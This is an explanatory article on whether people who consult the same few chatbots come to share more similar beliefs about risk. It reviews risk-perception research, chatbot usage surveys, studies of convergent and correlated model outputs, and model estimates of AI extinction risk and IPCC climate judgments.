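# Homogenized risk perception from widely shared language models

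## What it would mean for chatbots to make risk beliefs alike

Homogenized risk perception is a possible effect of AI chatbots in which people who ask the same few systems about danger come to hold more similar views of what is dangerous. Suppose a student in Ohio and a retired teacher in Leeds each ask a chatbot how dangerous it is to live near a nuclear reactor. Ten years ago, the student might have found an activist's website and the teacher a newspaper column. Now both may read much the same answer, and so may millions of others. If that answer persuades them, their beliefs become more alike, and if it is wrong, a great many people share the same error.

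A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that replies to questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to continue a piece of writing from an enormous amount of text. A handful of companies make the models that most people use, so a slant in one model could reach more readers than a slant in almost any newspaper. It doesn't follow that people's beliefs about risk are converging. To find out, researchers need to define what a belief about risk consists of and which changes in it would count as convergence.

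### How people judge a risk

In *Risk Perception*, Webler defines risk perceptions as "personal opinions about risks", and a risk as the chance that a specific threat will cause a specific harm. These perceptions include how likely and how bad a person thinks a hazard is, and how much it worries them. A person can think a hazard is likely and bad without worrying much about it. Webler mentions people who agree that the risks of climate change are high but still give the issue low priority.

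The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began to measure people's opinions about risk in the 1970s. In their method, the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards numerically, and researchers then look for the qualities of the hazards that explain the ratings. The aim was partly practical. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) argued that well-intended safety policies may fail if their designers do not understand how people think about hazards.

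In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein had four groups rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies: members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a community service organization called the Active Club, and experts on risk. Each participant gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the rest against it, so a rating of 200 meant twenty times as risky. The three lay groups agreed that motorcycles, other motor vehicles and handguns were highly risky, and that vaccinations and home appliances were relatively safe. But the League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while the Active Club ranked it eighth. The experts rated nuclear power much less risky than the lay groups did, and surgery, swimming and X-rays more risky.

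According to Webler, experts rated the risk of driving high and the public rated it low, the reverse of nuclear power. The ratings in *Rating the Risks* support the claim about nuclear power much better than the claim about driving, since every lay group put motor vehicles among the riskiest items. Driving better illustrates another of Webler's points, that people tend to see less risk where they feel in control.

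The researchers found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' average ratings followed those estimates so closely that the experts seemed to equate risk with annual deaths. Lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately, and fear of catastrophe partly explains why the two groups disagreed about reactors. Participants had estimated the deaths from nuclear power in an average year and how many times worse a disastrous year would be. Multiplying the two answers gives more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year for almost 40 percent of participants, and 100,000 or more for over a quarter. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment of the period, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later deaths from cancer.

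The four groups also rated every item on nine qualities, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily and whether they can think about it calmly or feel dread. Nuclear power was rated at or near the worst extreme on all nine. Participants rated X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more familiar, more voluntary and less dreadful. The ratings of dread and lethality, combined with people's own guesses about deaths, predicted the risk judgments of the students and League members almost perfectly. The experts' risk judgments were unrelated to any of the nine qualities.

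Later researchers often summarize the qualities as two dimensions, dread and the unknown, and this summary has partly held up. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including artificial intelligence. One dimension, close to the old dread factor, correlated at 0.82 with how risky people found an item. The second was weaker and did not fully match the "unknown" factor, because some measures of unfamiliarity were at least as closely related to dread. Still, the nine ratings together explained about 82 percent of the variation in average perceived risk across items.

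Researchers in this tradition usually average the ratings for each hazard, which helps explain why the public fears reactors more than X-rays. These averages don't measure how much people differ in their fear of reactors, and homogenization is a reduction in those differences.

Lay people can disagree with experts about a risk without being mistaken. Webler points out that they may care about things that a risk assessment omits, such as justice for farmworkers, or may know local facts that the experts missed. A chatbot that answers a question about danger with the expected number of deaths is therefore answering as an expert would, when the person may have been asking about more than deaths. If many people adopted that answer, they could become better informed about deaths but lose sight of some legitimate reasons for disagreement.

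### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

The claim that chatbots are making people think alike could mean at least four different things. A small example with invented figures shows two of them. Five people each estimate the chance, in percent, that a serious pandemic will begin within ten years, and then consult a chatbot.

| | Before | After a common shift | After a fall in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
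| Ana | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Ben | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Chloe | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Dev | 40 | 50 | 35 |
| Ema | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Average | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Standard deviation | 14 | 14 | 7 |

In a common shift, many people's beliefs move in the same direction. In the middle column, everyone's estimate has risen by ten points, so the group is more alarmed, but Ana and Ema are as far apart as before. In the last column, everyone has moved halfway toward a chatbot's answer of 30 percent. The average is unchanged, but the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, has halved. Only this second change is homogenization in the strict sense. A poll that reported only averages would show the common shift but not the homogenization.

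In practice, consulting chatbots could easily produce both changes at once. It could also widen the spread of risk beliefs, depending on who asks and how far each person's beliefs shift.

Errors are correlated when people tend to make them on the same questions and in the same direction. If the right answer was 30 percent, Ana was 20 points too low before the consultation and Ema 20 points too high, so their errors cancelled in the average. After the common shift, the average is ten points too high, although the five are no closer to one another. One such error is little evidence of correlation, because any group is sometimes wrong. But if the five also overstate the danger of chemical spills and reactor accidents after asking the same chatbot, their errors are correlated, and pooling their opinions no longer removes them. Convergence does not always have this effect. In the last column,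 the five have moved closer together around the right answer.

Beliefs are synchronized when they change at the same time. If the five read the same answer in five different years, their beliefs may end up alike without being synchronized. If a company alters its model overnight and all five consult it that week, their beliefs can change together. Beliefs could change together long before chatbots. People give extra weight to recent events, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic, and Webler's example is that an unusually hot week makes people more attentive to a message about global warming. A whole region can have the same hot week. A chatbot might synchronize beliefs across many regions without any such event.

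### The causal chain

For shared chatbots to homogenize risk perception, several things have to happen in turn:

1. Similar answers: the chatbots that people consult give much the same account of a hazard, either because one product serves most users or because rival products agree.
2. Exposure: a large number of people read that account.
3. Individual change: the readers revise their beliefs, and the revision lasts.
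4. Aggregate change: the revisions narrow the spread across the population, and do not cancel out or disappear among the people who never asked.
5. Consequences: the narrower spread affects something that matters, such as how many people vaccinate or which safety policies voters support.

The same chain applies to the other three outcomes, but with a different fourth step. For example, a change in a single popular model can produce synchrony whether or not competing models change.

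Tracing a hazard through society to its public effects is an old idea. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed a framework that combined technical assessment with psychology, sociology and culture to explain why risks that experts consider minor can provoke strong public concern. Chatbots would be a new stage between the technical assessment and the public.

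Weakness in any link weakens the claim, and modest weaknesses multiply. Suppose a chatbot gives everyone the same answer about some hazard, but only one adult in ten asks, and each of them moves a fifth of the way toward that answer. If the askers started out with much the same beliefs as everyone else, the population's average belief moves only a fiftieth of the way.

There is some evidence that the link between using a chatbot and changing one's beliefs can fail even under favourable conditions. In *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) had people who were already concerned about the climate discuss with a chatbot which personal actions cut emissions most. Afterwards, those who used an ordinary chatbot ranked the actions about as inaccurately as people who had done nothing. Those who used a version with climate facts in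 its instructions did better.

Survey correlations are weaker evidence about the third link. KFF, an American health policy research organization, found that people who turn to social media or AI chatbots at least weekly for health information are more likely than others to endorse false claims about vaccines. The chatbots may have misled them, but people who doubt vaccines may also look for alternatives to their doctor. The finding also groups social media with chatbots, so it can't separate their effects.

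### How many people ask, and about what

The companies' own user totals are very large. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in late September. For Google's Gemini app, The Decoder reported 950 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, up from 750 million in February. These figures cannot be added together, because many people use both products and a monthly count includes people who opened the app once.

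In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 percent of American adults use chatbots. Its February survey, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026), found that 24 percent of adults used them daily, and that 44 percent used ChatGPT, 24 percent Gemini, and 17 percent Microsoft's Copilot. Use is therefore concentrated in a few products, though about half of adults do not use chatbots.

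News is still a minor use of chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reported that 10 percent of people worldwide get news from a chatbot in a given week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, and that only 1 percent call AI their main source. The survey reached almost 100,000 people in 48 markets (Reuters Institute, 2026). Press Gazette noted that the share is not rising in Britain or the United States. Among heavy followers of the news, 18 percent use chatbots for it, compared with 7 percent of casual followers. This probably weakens the effect on beliefs, since the people most exposed to chatbot news also see the most other sources. Trust has the opposite effect, as 44 percent of chatbot users trust the news they get from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users.

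Health is a bigger use, though estimates vary with the wording of the question. In Pew's February survey, 20 percent of American adults said they use chatbots for medical advice. In June, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reported that 34 percent used them for at least one of eight listed health-related reasons. The different wording probably accounts for much of the increase. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) put the figure at 32 percent for the past year. KFF (2026) later found that 29 percent used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17 percent two years before, while 71 percent did so occasionally or never. People also get health information from other sources. In an earlier Pew survey, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for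 accurate health information*, 85 percent got it from doctors and other providers at least sometimes, and 22 percent from chatbots.

None of this measures how many people ask a chatbot how dangerous something is. The health reasons that Kikuchi and colleagues recorded are mostly personal: 25 percent of adults want to find out what is causing their symptoms, and 20 percent want help with lab results. Someone who asks about a rash may learn something about the danger of measles, but people with different symptoms will get different answers. In news, the most common request is a follow-up question, which may or may not be about a hazard. Pew found that 42 percent of adults use chatbots to search for information, but that category covers almost any topic. On climate, Remshard and colleagues call it "plausible" that concerned people will increasingly ask chatbots which actions help most. They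 did not count how many do, and asking what helps is different from asking how bad the danger is.

The user counts also leave out people who read AI answers without opening a chatbot. Google now places generated summaries above many of its search results. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) described those summaries and the company's conversational AI Mode as "one seamless search experience". Sixty percent of American adults told Pew Research Center that they read such summaries, a larger share than use chatbots. A person who searches for the name of a disease may therefore get a language model's account of it without choosing to consult one.

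## Why different models give similar answers

People divide their questions among ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and other products, so it matters whether different models agree. On simple questions, they agree surprisingly often. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to answer prompts such as "Name a tree" in one word. Hundreds of trees would have been valid answers, but 95 percent of the responses were "oak". For tools, 95 percent were "hammer", and for flowers, 92 percent were "rose". Across the 96 categories tested, the most common answer had a median share of 58 percent.

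People have favourite answers too. For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with earlier surveys in which American students listed examples. On average, the most common first answer made up 36 percent of the students' first answers and 69 percent of the models' answers. Only 31 percent of the students began with oak. The comparison is rough because the students were listing as many examples as they could, and a broader group of people would probably have varied more. The students varied less than the models when naming a country, with two-thirds choosing the United States, which the models gave twice in 820 answers.

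Consulting several chatbots helps less than one might hope because different models often give similar answers. When a model did not name ketchup as a condiment, it named mustard 91 percent of the time. But judging a danger is very different from naming a condiment, and whether models also give similar answers about risk depends partly on what causes the similarity.

### Where the similarity comes from

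Developers take much of their training text from the public internet, and models trained on the same websites may well repeat the same claims. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests this as one possible reason why models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make similar errors when forecasting events. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared more than 70 models but could not determine why the models gave similar answers, because developers keep training details private. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on separate collections of text, which neither study did.

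Parikh tested base models, which have learned from text but have not been trained to answer questions. For each category, Parikh took about six of the answers that finished models give most often and checked which one a base model rated likeliest. In 56 to 68 percent of categories, the base model's top choice was also the finished models' most common answer, compared with 17 percent by chance. Preferences like the one for oak therefore seem to arise largely in the first stage of training. The result does not show how much two companies' training texts overlap.

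How models learn may matter as well as the text they learn from. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that training models to predict the next word, or piece of a word, favours common continuations over unusual ones. They add that the training text already over-represents dominant languages, cultures and ideologies. On this account, a model that answers a question about a hazard will tend to repeat the most common claim in its training text. Their article is a review that supports this point by argument and reports no experiment isolating the effect.

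Models do not appear to give similar answers merely because they echo common words. If they did, the favourite answer in each category would usually be the most common word, but Parikh found this in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet the models answered "potato" 4 times in 828 when asked for a vegetable. If they had drawn their answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourite would have taken about 12 percent of answers on average, but it took 63 percent. The models could still be echoing how often people offer a word as an example of a category, which is not the same as how often the word appears in print.

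Researchers have tested post-training, which turns a base model into a chatbot, more directly than any other cause. It usually begins with fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example questions and answers, and continues with training on answers that people or programs have ranked. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, measured how similar a model's answers were after each stage in two families of openly available models. The answers were already much alike after fine-tuning, and the later stages made them only slightly more similar.

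Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model to find out whether fine-tuning creates the similarity or only brings it out. They used 950 general examples and added 30 metaphors to teach the model what a metaphor should look like. None of the 30 concerned the five topics they later tested: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The fine-tuned model still tended to repeat one comparison for each topic except hope.

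They then added a single metaphor for each topic. When it used the comparison that the model already used most often, that comparison rose to between 48 and 92 percent of answers. When it used the sixth most frequent comparison, the share stayed between 1 and 12 percent. For comparisons with food, such as time as a sandwich, one example had no effect, and the model adopted the sandwich comparison only after five to seven copies. Fine-tuning seems to strengthen preferences that a model already has. The experiment isolates this effect well, but only for metaphors in one small model.

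Other models lose variety at other points in post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two versions of a model, both of which had gone through the same three stages. The version built to reason before answering lost most of its variety in fine-tuning, and the ordinary version lost it in training on ranked answers. Post-training can also make answers more varied. Parikh compared two DeepSeek models that share a base. One gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, and the other in only 7.

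These experiments show that post-training affects how concentrated a model's answers are, but not that rival companies train their models toward the same preferences, which *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests as another possible reason for shared errors. Reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training, might also contribute. Jiang and colleagues compared reward models' scores with ratings from 25 people per answer, and found that the scores matched the ratings less closely for answers that people rated about equally good. If a reward model arbitrarily scores one of several equally good answers highest, training could push a chatbot toward that answer. This is weak evidence, though, because correlations tend to fall whenever the scores being compared lie close together.

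Models may also give similar answers because they were trained on one another's outputs. Developers sometimes do this on purpose, and they may also collect model outputs from the web by accident. Jiang and colleagues list this as a possible reason that models from different companies agree, but they did not test it. According to Parikh, DeepSeek trained one of its chat models on the outputs of its own reasoning model.

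Parikh also found that the 105 models, when asked to "pick a word", chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples for OLMo, an openly documented model, but some of those 395 contain the output of an artificial random-word tool that returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. The largest OLMo base model never gave the word in 199 attempts, but did so 14 percent of the time after fine-tuning. This suggests that the examples containing the tool's output may contribute to the preference, but a proper test would require removing them and training the model again.

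The last possible explanation is retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up documents, such as web pages, before it answers. Two chatbots that find the same official page about a vaccine's side effects could give similar answers even if their training had nothing in common. This seems likely but remains a conjecture, because experiments with retrieval have mostly examined how much one model's answers vary and have not measured how closely different models agree.

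### Longer answers to open questions

Jiang and colleagues studied longer answers, which leave more room for variety than one-word answers. They collected about 26,000 requests from real chatbot conversations, all with many acceptable answers, and chose 100 for testing. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. The researchers then converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two answers with nearly the same meaning should have a similarity close to 1.

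When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from rival companies in different countries, reached 0.81. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, both produced phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching". Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

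A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues noted that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that this is too easy a standard, since any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* presents this baseline only as a guide to the scale.

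Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and another to a thief. These pairs typically had similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. A high score therefore does not prove that two answers express the same idea. Some of the original effect remains, however, because pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs.

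The best-known example held up in an altered form. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time fell into two main groups, rivers and weavers. In a set of the original answers, Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90 percent and weaving in about 3 percent. The answers still showed little diversity, with one dominant idea and many rare ones. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team knew how often people would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small pilot with online participants, but dropped the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

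Parikh's one-word test avoids the trouble with embeddings, since two answers either match or they don't, and it includes a human comparison. Together, the two approaches provide good evidence that models converge when many answers are equally acceptable. But questions about danger, such as the risk of a vaccine, usually have some answers that are better than others, so models might agree simply because they are all correct.

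### The same wrong answers

Two models may give the same answer because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares only their mistakes. It uses two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. Stanford's HELM covers 71 models and about 14,000 questions, and a leaderboard on the website Hugging Face covers 349 models and about 12,000 questions. For every pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had given the same wrong answer.

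When two models both got a question wrong on HELM, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company matched more often, as did models with the same underlying design. But one of the closest pairs was a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between. The two gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

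More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer errors but share more of those that remain. The study is from 2025 and covers models that are now old. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a newer but narrower test, also found shared errors. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84 percent, worse than the best single model at 91 percent, although for 98 percent of the questions at least one model was right.

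This evidence does not prove that shared training causes models to give similar answers. Students who have never met also make the same mistakes, because some questions are hard and some wrong answers are tempting. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) examines how much these factors matter. Monoculture here means that many people or institutions rely on models that behave alike. Nikhil Garg had also worked on *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

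Two unrelated models can agree more often than their overall scores would predict if some questions are harder than others. Suppose each model answers half of the questions on a test correctly. If every question is equally hard, both will be right a quarter of the time and both wrong a quarter of the time, so their results should match on 50 percent of questions. Now suppose half of the questions are easy, with each model having a 90 percent chance of being right, and half are hard, with each having a 10 percent chance. Each model still scores 50 percent, but their results now match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, of questions. A researcher who ignored difficulty would find 32 percentage points of excess agreement between the two unrelated models.

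Jo and colleagues reanalysed both of the collections that Kim and colleagues had used, and estimated the difficulty of every answer option. On HELM, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. The models might therefore be independent, but the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, and the method will attribute the models' agreement to difficulty.

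The amount of excess agreement measured between models depends on which models are compared. Jo and colleagues found almost none when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, though these presumably have a good deal in common. A question that all of them missed was counted as difficult, so missing it together was not treated as excess agreement. The agreement reappeared when the researchers added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right. The choice of questions can also change the result. Jo and colleagues also proved that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain away any pattern of agreement. On HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or too alike for the method to work. On Hugging Face, the models fell into groups that matched their developers more closely than their strengths, and the researchers concluded that some monoculture there is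 real.

This dispute matters less for public beliefs about risk than for choosing a remedy. If a million people read the same mistaken estimate of a reactor's danger, they end up with the same mistaken belief, whether the models were trained alike or the question was hard. A model built differently might correct an error caused by shared training. Using a greater variety of models will help much less if the question would mislead anyone, and in that case human experts may be making the same error.

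### Counting different claims

Multiple-choice questions are also unlike most of what people ask. A typical answer about nuclear power contains a dozen or more separate claims, and a chatbot could vary these from one answer to the next. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured that variety in *What and Whose Knowledge?*. They tested 27 models, released between late 2022 and 2025, on 155 topics. Thirty topics were general, including nuclear weapons, and most of the rest were people and events from 12 countries. The researchers put each topic into 200 different requests, such as one for an essay, and collected 1.7 million responses. A language model split these into 70 million claims, and a second program grouped claims that meant the same thing.

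To express the variety as one number, Wright and colleagues borrowed a measure that ecologists use for the diversity of species:

D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of all claims that belong to one group, and Σ means adding up the result for every group. In an invented example, if a model makes four claims about nuclear power, each a quarter of the time, D is 4. If it makes one of them 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time, D falls to about 2.6, which means its answers are as varied as if it made 2.6 claims equally often. If it always makes the same claim, D is 1. A model with twice the score is, in this sense, twice as diverse.

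Larger samples include more rare claims, which would favour whichever model had written the most, so the researchers trimmed the samples until each was about equally complete. For comparison, they applied the same measure to up to 40 web pages from a Google search on each topic.

The models became more diverse over the three years, with every family except Qwen improving. GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621, but the web pages scored 3,110, about 19 percent higher. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages was less complete. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reported that GPT-5 gave at least 18.7 percent less varied information than Google, but that percentage is how much higher the web pages scored than GPT-5. By these scores, GPT-5 was about 16 percent less varied.

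Without retrieval, the models' diversity scores averaged about 940. Scores rose by about 660 when Wright and colleagues supplied passages from the search results, and they rose most for topics on which those results were themselves varied. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, and the researchers guess that this may be because larger models memorize more. In five of the eight countries where the researchers could make the comparison, the models' claims about local topics reflected the English Wikipedia more than the one in the local language.

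The rise over time is encouraging, and it contradicts the idea that models are getting steadily narrower. It seems to conflict with Parikh's finding that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist from one release to the next, but the two measures are very different. A model could become more predictable when asked to name one tree and still include a wider range of facts in its essays.

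Wright and colleagues measured how varied each model's claims were, not how much the models differed from each other. Two models could each make thousands of claims and draw them from the same list. Every model in the study received passages from the same 20 search results, so retrieval could have made each model's claims more varied while making the models' answers more alike.

The comparison with web search also describes what a population could read, but few people open 40 pages on a topic or ask a chatbot about it in 200 ways. A more varied set of claims is not necessarily better, either. Forty pages about vaccines may differ partly because some are wrong, and the measure counts false claims the same way as true ones.

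### Shared wording and shared ideas

Even when texts become more alike, the ideas in them may not. Computer code makes this easier to check, because two programs can use the same names and layout but solve a problem in different ways. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) analysed 61,565 programs submitted to contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. After ChatGPT appeared, the wording of the programs grew more similar within each contest, but their methods stayed about as varied as before.

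The clearest case of convergence is the choice of "seed", an arbitrary number that programmers often set so that others can reproduce a program's random steps. Many used 42 even before ChatGPT, as a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. By May 2026, 92 percent of the programs that set a seed used 42 at least once. Burtch also found that programs with more signs of AI writing in their comments were more likely to use 42. This is a correlation, and other things changed over those years, but the timing is consistent with AI influence.

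The result for methods is only partly reassuring. Contests in which more of the code seemed to come from AI had slightly more similar methods by one of two measures, though the link was only about half as strong as for wording. Kaggle also rewards people for finding an approach their rivals have missed, an incentive that someone asking about vaccine safety doesn't have.

Burtch suggests that programmers make the choices they care about themselves and leave the rest to the model, and that the choices left to the model are the ones that converge. If so, answers about risk may converge more than code does, because a contestant who asks for help with a program often already has a method in mind, while a person who asks how dangerous it is to live near a reactor leaves the main judgment to the chatbot. Two chatbots could also describe that danger in nearly the same words but give probabilities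 that differ by a factor of ten, or give the same probability in different words. Comparing their wording or counting their claims would not show whether their estimates agree.

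## What models say about the risks of AI, climate change and disease

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely it is that future advances in AI will drive humanity extinct or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Kauk put the question to the models on 6 November 2026. It came word for word from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, so Kauk could compare the models' answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who had answered it.

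| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The researchers' answers varied about five times as much as the models' answers. Roughly one researcher in twenty answered 70 percent or more, and at least as many answered zero. Someone who consulted several chatbots would not see this range and might conclude that informed people agree on about 10 percent. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey "a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans".

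The models' median estimate is twice the researchers' median, but their mean is lower than the researchers' mean because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. If all 1,321 researchers replaced their own estimates with 10 percent, at least half would be raising their estimates, yet the group's mean would fall by about six points. Nobody knows the true probability, so neither comparison can show that 10 percent is wrong.

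### How well the comparison holds up

Kauk asked each model five times and averaged the answers, whereas each researcher answered once. Averaging removes some of the randomness in a model's answers, so the models look more alike than a user would find them. How much more alike can be roughly estimated from the study's reliability figures, which measure the share of variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between models rather than chance differences between runs. Reliability was 0.85 for averages of five answers and 0.54 for single answers.

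The models' single answers have an estimated standard deviation of roughly 5.8 points. They vary about a quarter more than the averages, which had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, but only a quarter as much as the researchers' answers. The estimate starts from the variance of the averages (the standard deviation squared), which is about 21.2. Lasting differences account for 85 percent of that, or 18.0. The same 18.0 should be 54 percent of the variance of single answers, so that variance is 18.0 ÷ 0.54, or about 33.3, and its square root is roughly 5.8. The estimate is approximate because Kauk calculated the reliabilities across every combination of model and reasoning setting, while the 4.6 describes the models at their default settings.

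By the same calculation, chance accounts for nearly half of the variance in single answers. Two people who ask the same model the same question could get noticeably different figures, so even if everyone relied entirely on one model, they would not all get the same number.

The comparison has other weaknesses that are harder to quantify. The researchers answered in 2023 and the models in late 2026, and some of the researchers have probably changed their minds since. Kauk used a single English prompt, required one probability in a fixed format, and gave the models no web access. Most people would ask in their own words, through a product that can search, and might get a summary of the experts' disagreement instead of a number. Kauk also counted every model equally, including many that few people have heard of. The answers the public reads come from a handful of products, and could vary by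 either more or less than 4.6 points.

I would expect a looser question to produce more varied wording, but it is much less clear that it would produce more varied estimates.

### Newer and more expensive models

The models' estimates are getting closer together. Their standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026, the midpoint of the sample, and 3.4 among those released from then on. The newer models did not give higher estimates, but they did express more uncertainty. Each model had to give a 90 percent interval along with its best guess, and the upper ends of these intervals were higher in newer models. A reader who noticed the interval would see more uncertainty than one who remembered only the 10 percent.

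More expensive models gave higher estimates. In Kauk's statistical model, the predicted estimate rises from 7.0 percent for a typical language model costing $0.03 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input to 13.2 percent for one costing $16. Kauk treats price as a rough stand-in for capability. If the same pattern held in consumer products, people on free plans would tend to read lower estimates than paying customers, which would leave some variety in what the public sees.

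Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than those from American developers, but the evidence is weak because a joint test of all the regions was not statistically significant. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its best guess, but going from the medium to the maximum setting raised the upper end of its interval by 2.7 points.

The models agreed even more closely about the cause. Kauk had them choose the most likely one from four options, shuffled each time: loss of control over AI, a competitive race to deploy it, failures within organizations, and malicious use. The models chose loss of control in 88 percent of their answers and the race in 10 percent. Almost no model chose malicious use. Kauk reports no matching answers from people, so it isn't clear whether this is unusual, and models that could choose only one cause couldn't say that several would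 act together. But the cause may matter to readers as much as the number, because someone who pictures people losing control of AI could easily support different laws from someone who pictures terrorists using it.

Kauk doubts that the 10 percent figure is an independent judgment. In 18 percent of the answers, the explanation mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and published polls of AI researchers may well be in the training data. Kauk also raises the possibility that newer models draw partly on some knowledge of their own abilities, which would fit the higher estimates from more capable models. The study can't separate the two explanations. To do so, Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training and checking whether the 10 percent figure still appears.

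### Climate change

Climate change allows a stricter test because the models can be compared with an expert consensus. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes graded judgments of climate impacts and of how firmly the evidence supports each finding.

*Climate in the Machine* (2025), a doctoral thesis at City University of Hong Kong, compared expert ratings from the IPCC's 2023 Synthesis Report with ratings by OpenAI's GPT models. The models systematically overstated the impacts of climate change. The gap was especially large when the prompt told them to answer as a climate scientist, which suggests that asking a chatbot to answer like an expert doesn't necessarily bring it closer to expert opinion. Compared with one model that did not overstate the impacts, those that did gave answers that centred more on risk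 and covered a narrower range of concepts. Because the thesis compared only GPT models with the IPCC ratings, it can't show that other companies' models share the error.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) tested a broader set of models in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. The IPCC labels many of its statements as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. Lacombe and colleagues hid these labels on 300 statements and had models guess them. The best model without web search, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 48.7 percent of the time, compared with 36.2 percent for three college-educated people without climate expertise and 25 percent for random guessing.

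To measure the direction of the errors, the researchers scored the four levels from 0 to 3. Nearly every model overstated the experts' confidence on average, by 0.07 of a level for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.28 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for the larger of two Llama 3 models from Meta. The smaller Llama showed almost no overstatement. The models overstated confidence mostly on statements that the experts had marked low or medium. The scale explains part of this, because a wrong guess about a "low" statement can only be too high, but it doesn't explain why the models overstated confidence on average across all the statements.

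Overstating certainty is different from overstating danger, and can even make a danger look smaller. If experts have low confidence that storms in some region will weaken, a model that reports high confidence makes the future look safer than the experts think it is. The result of Lacombe and colleagues therefore supports the claim that models understate scientific doubt, but adds little to the claim that they exaggerate climate impacts.

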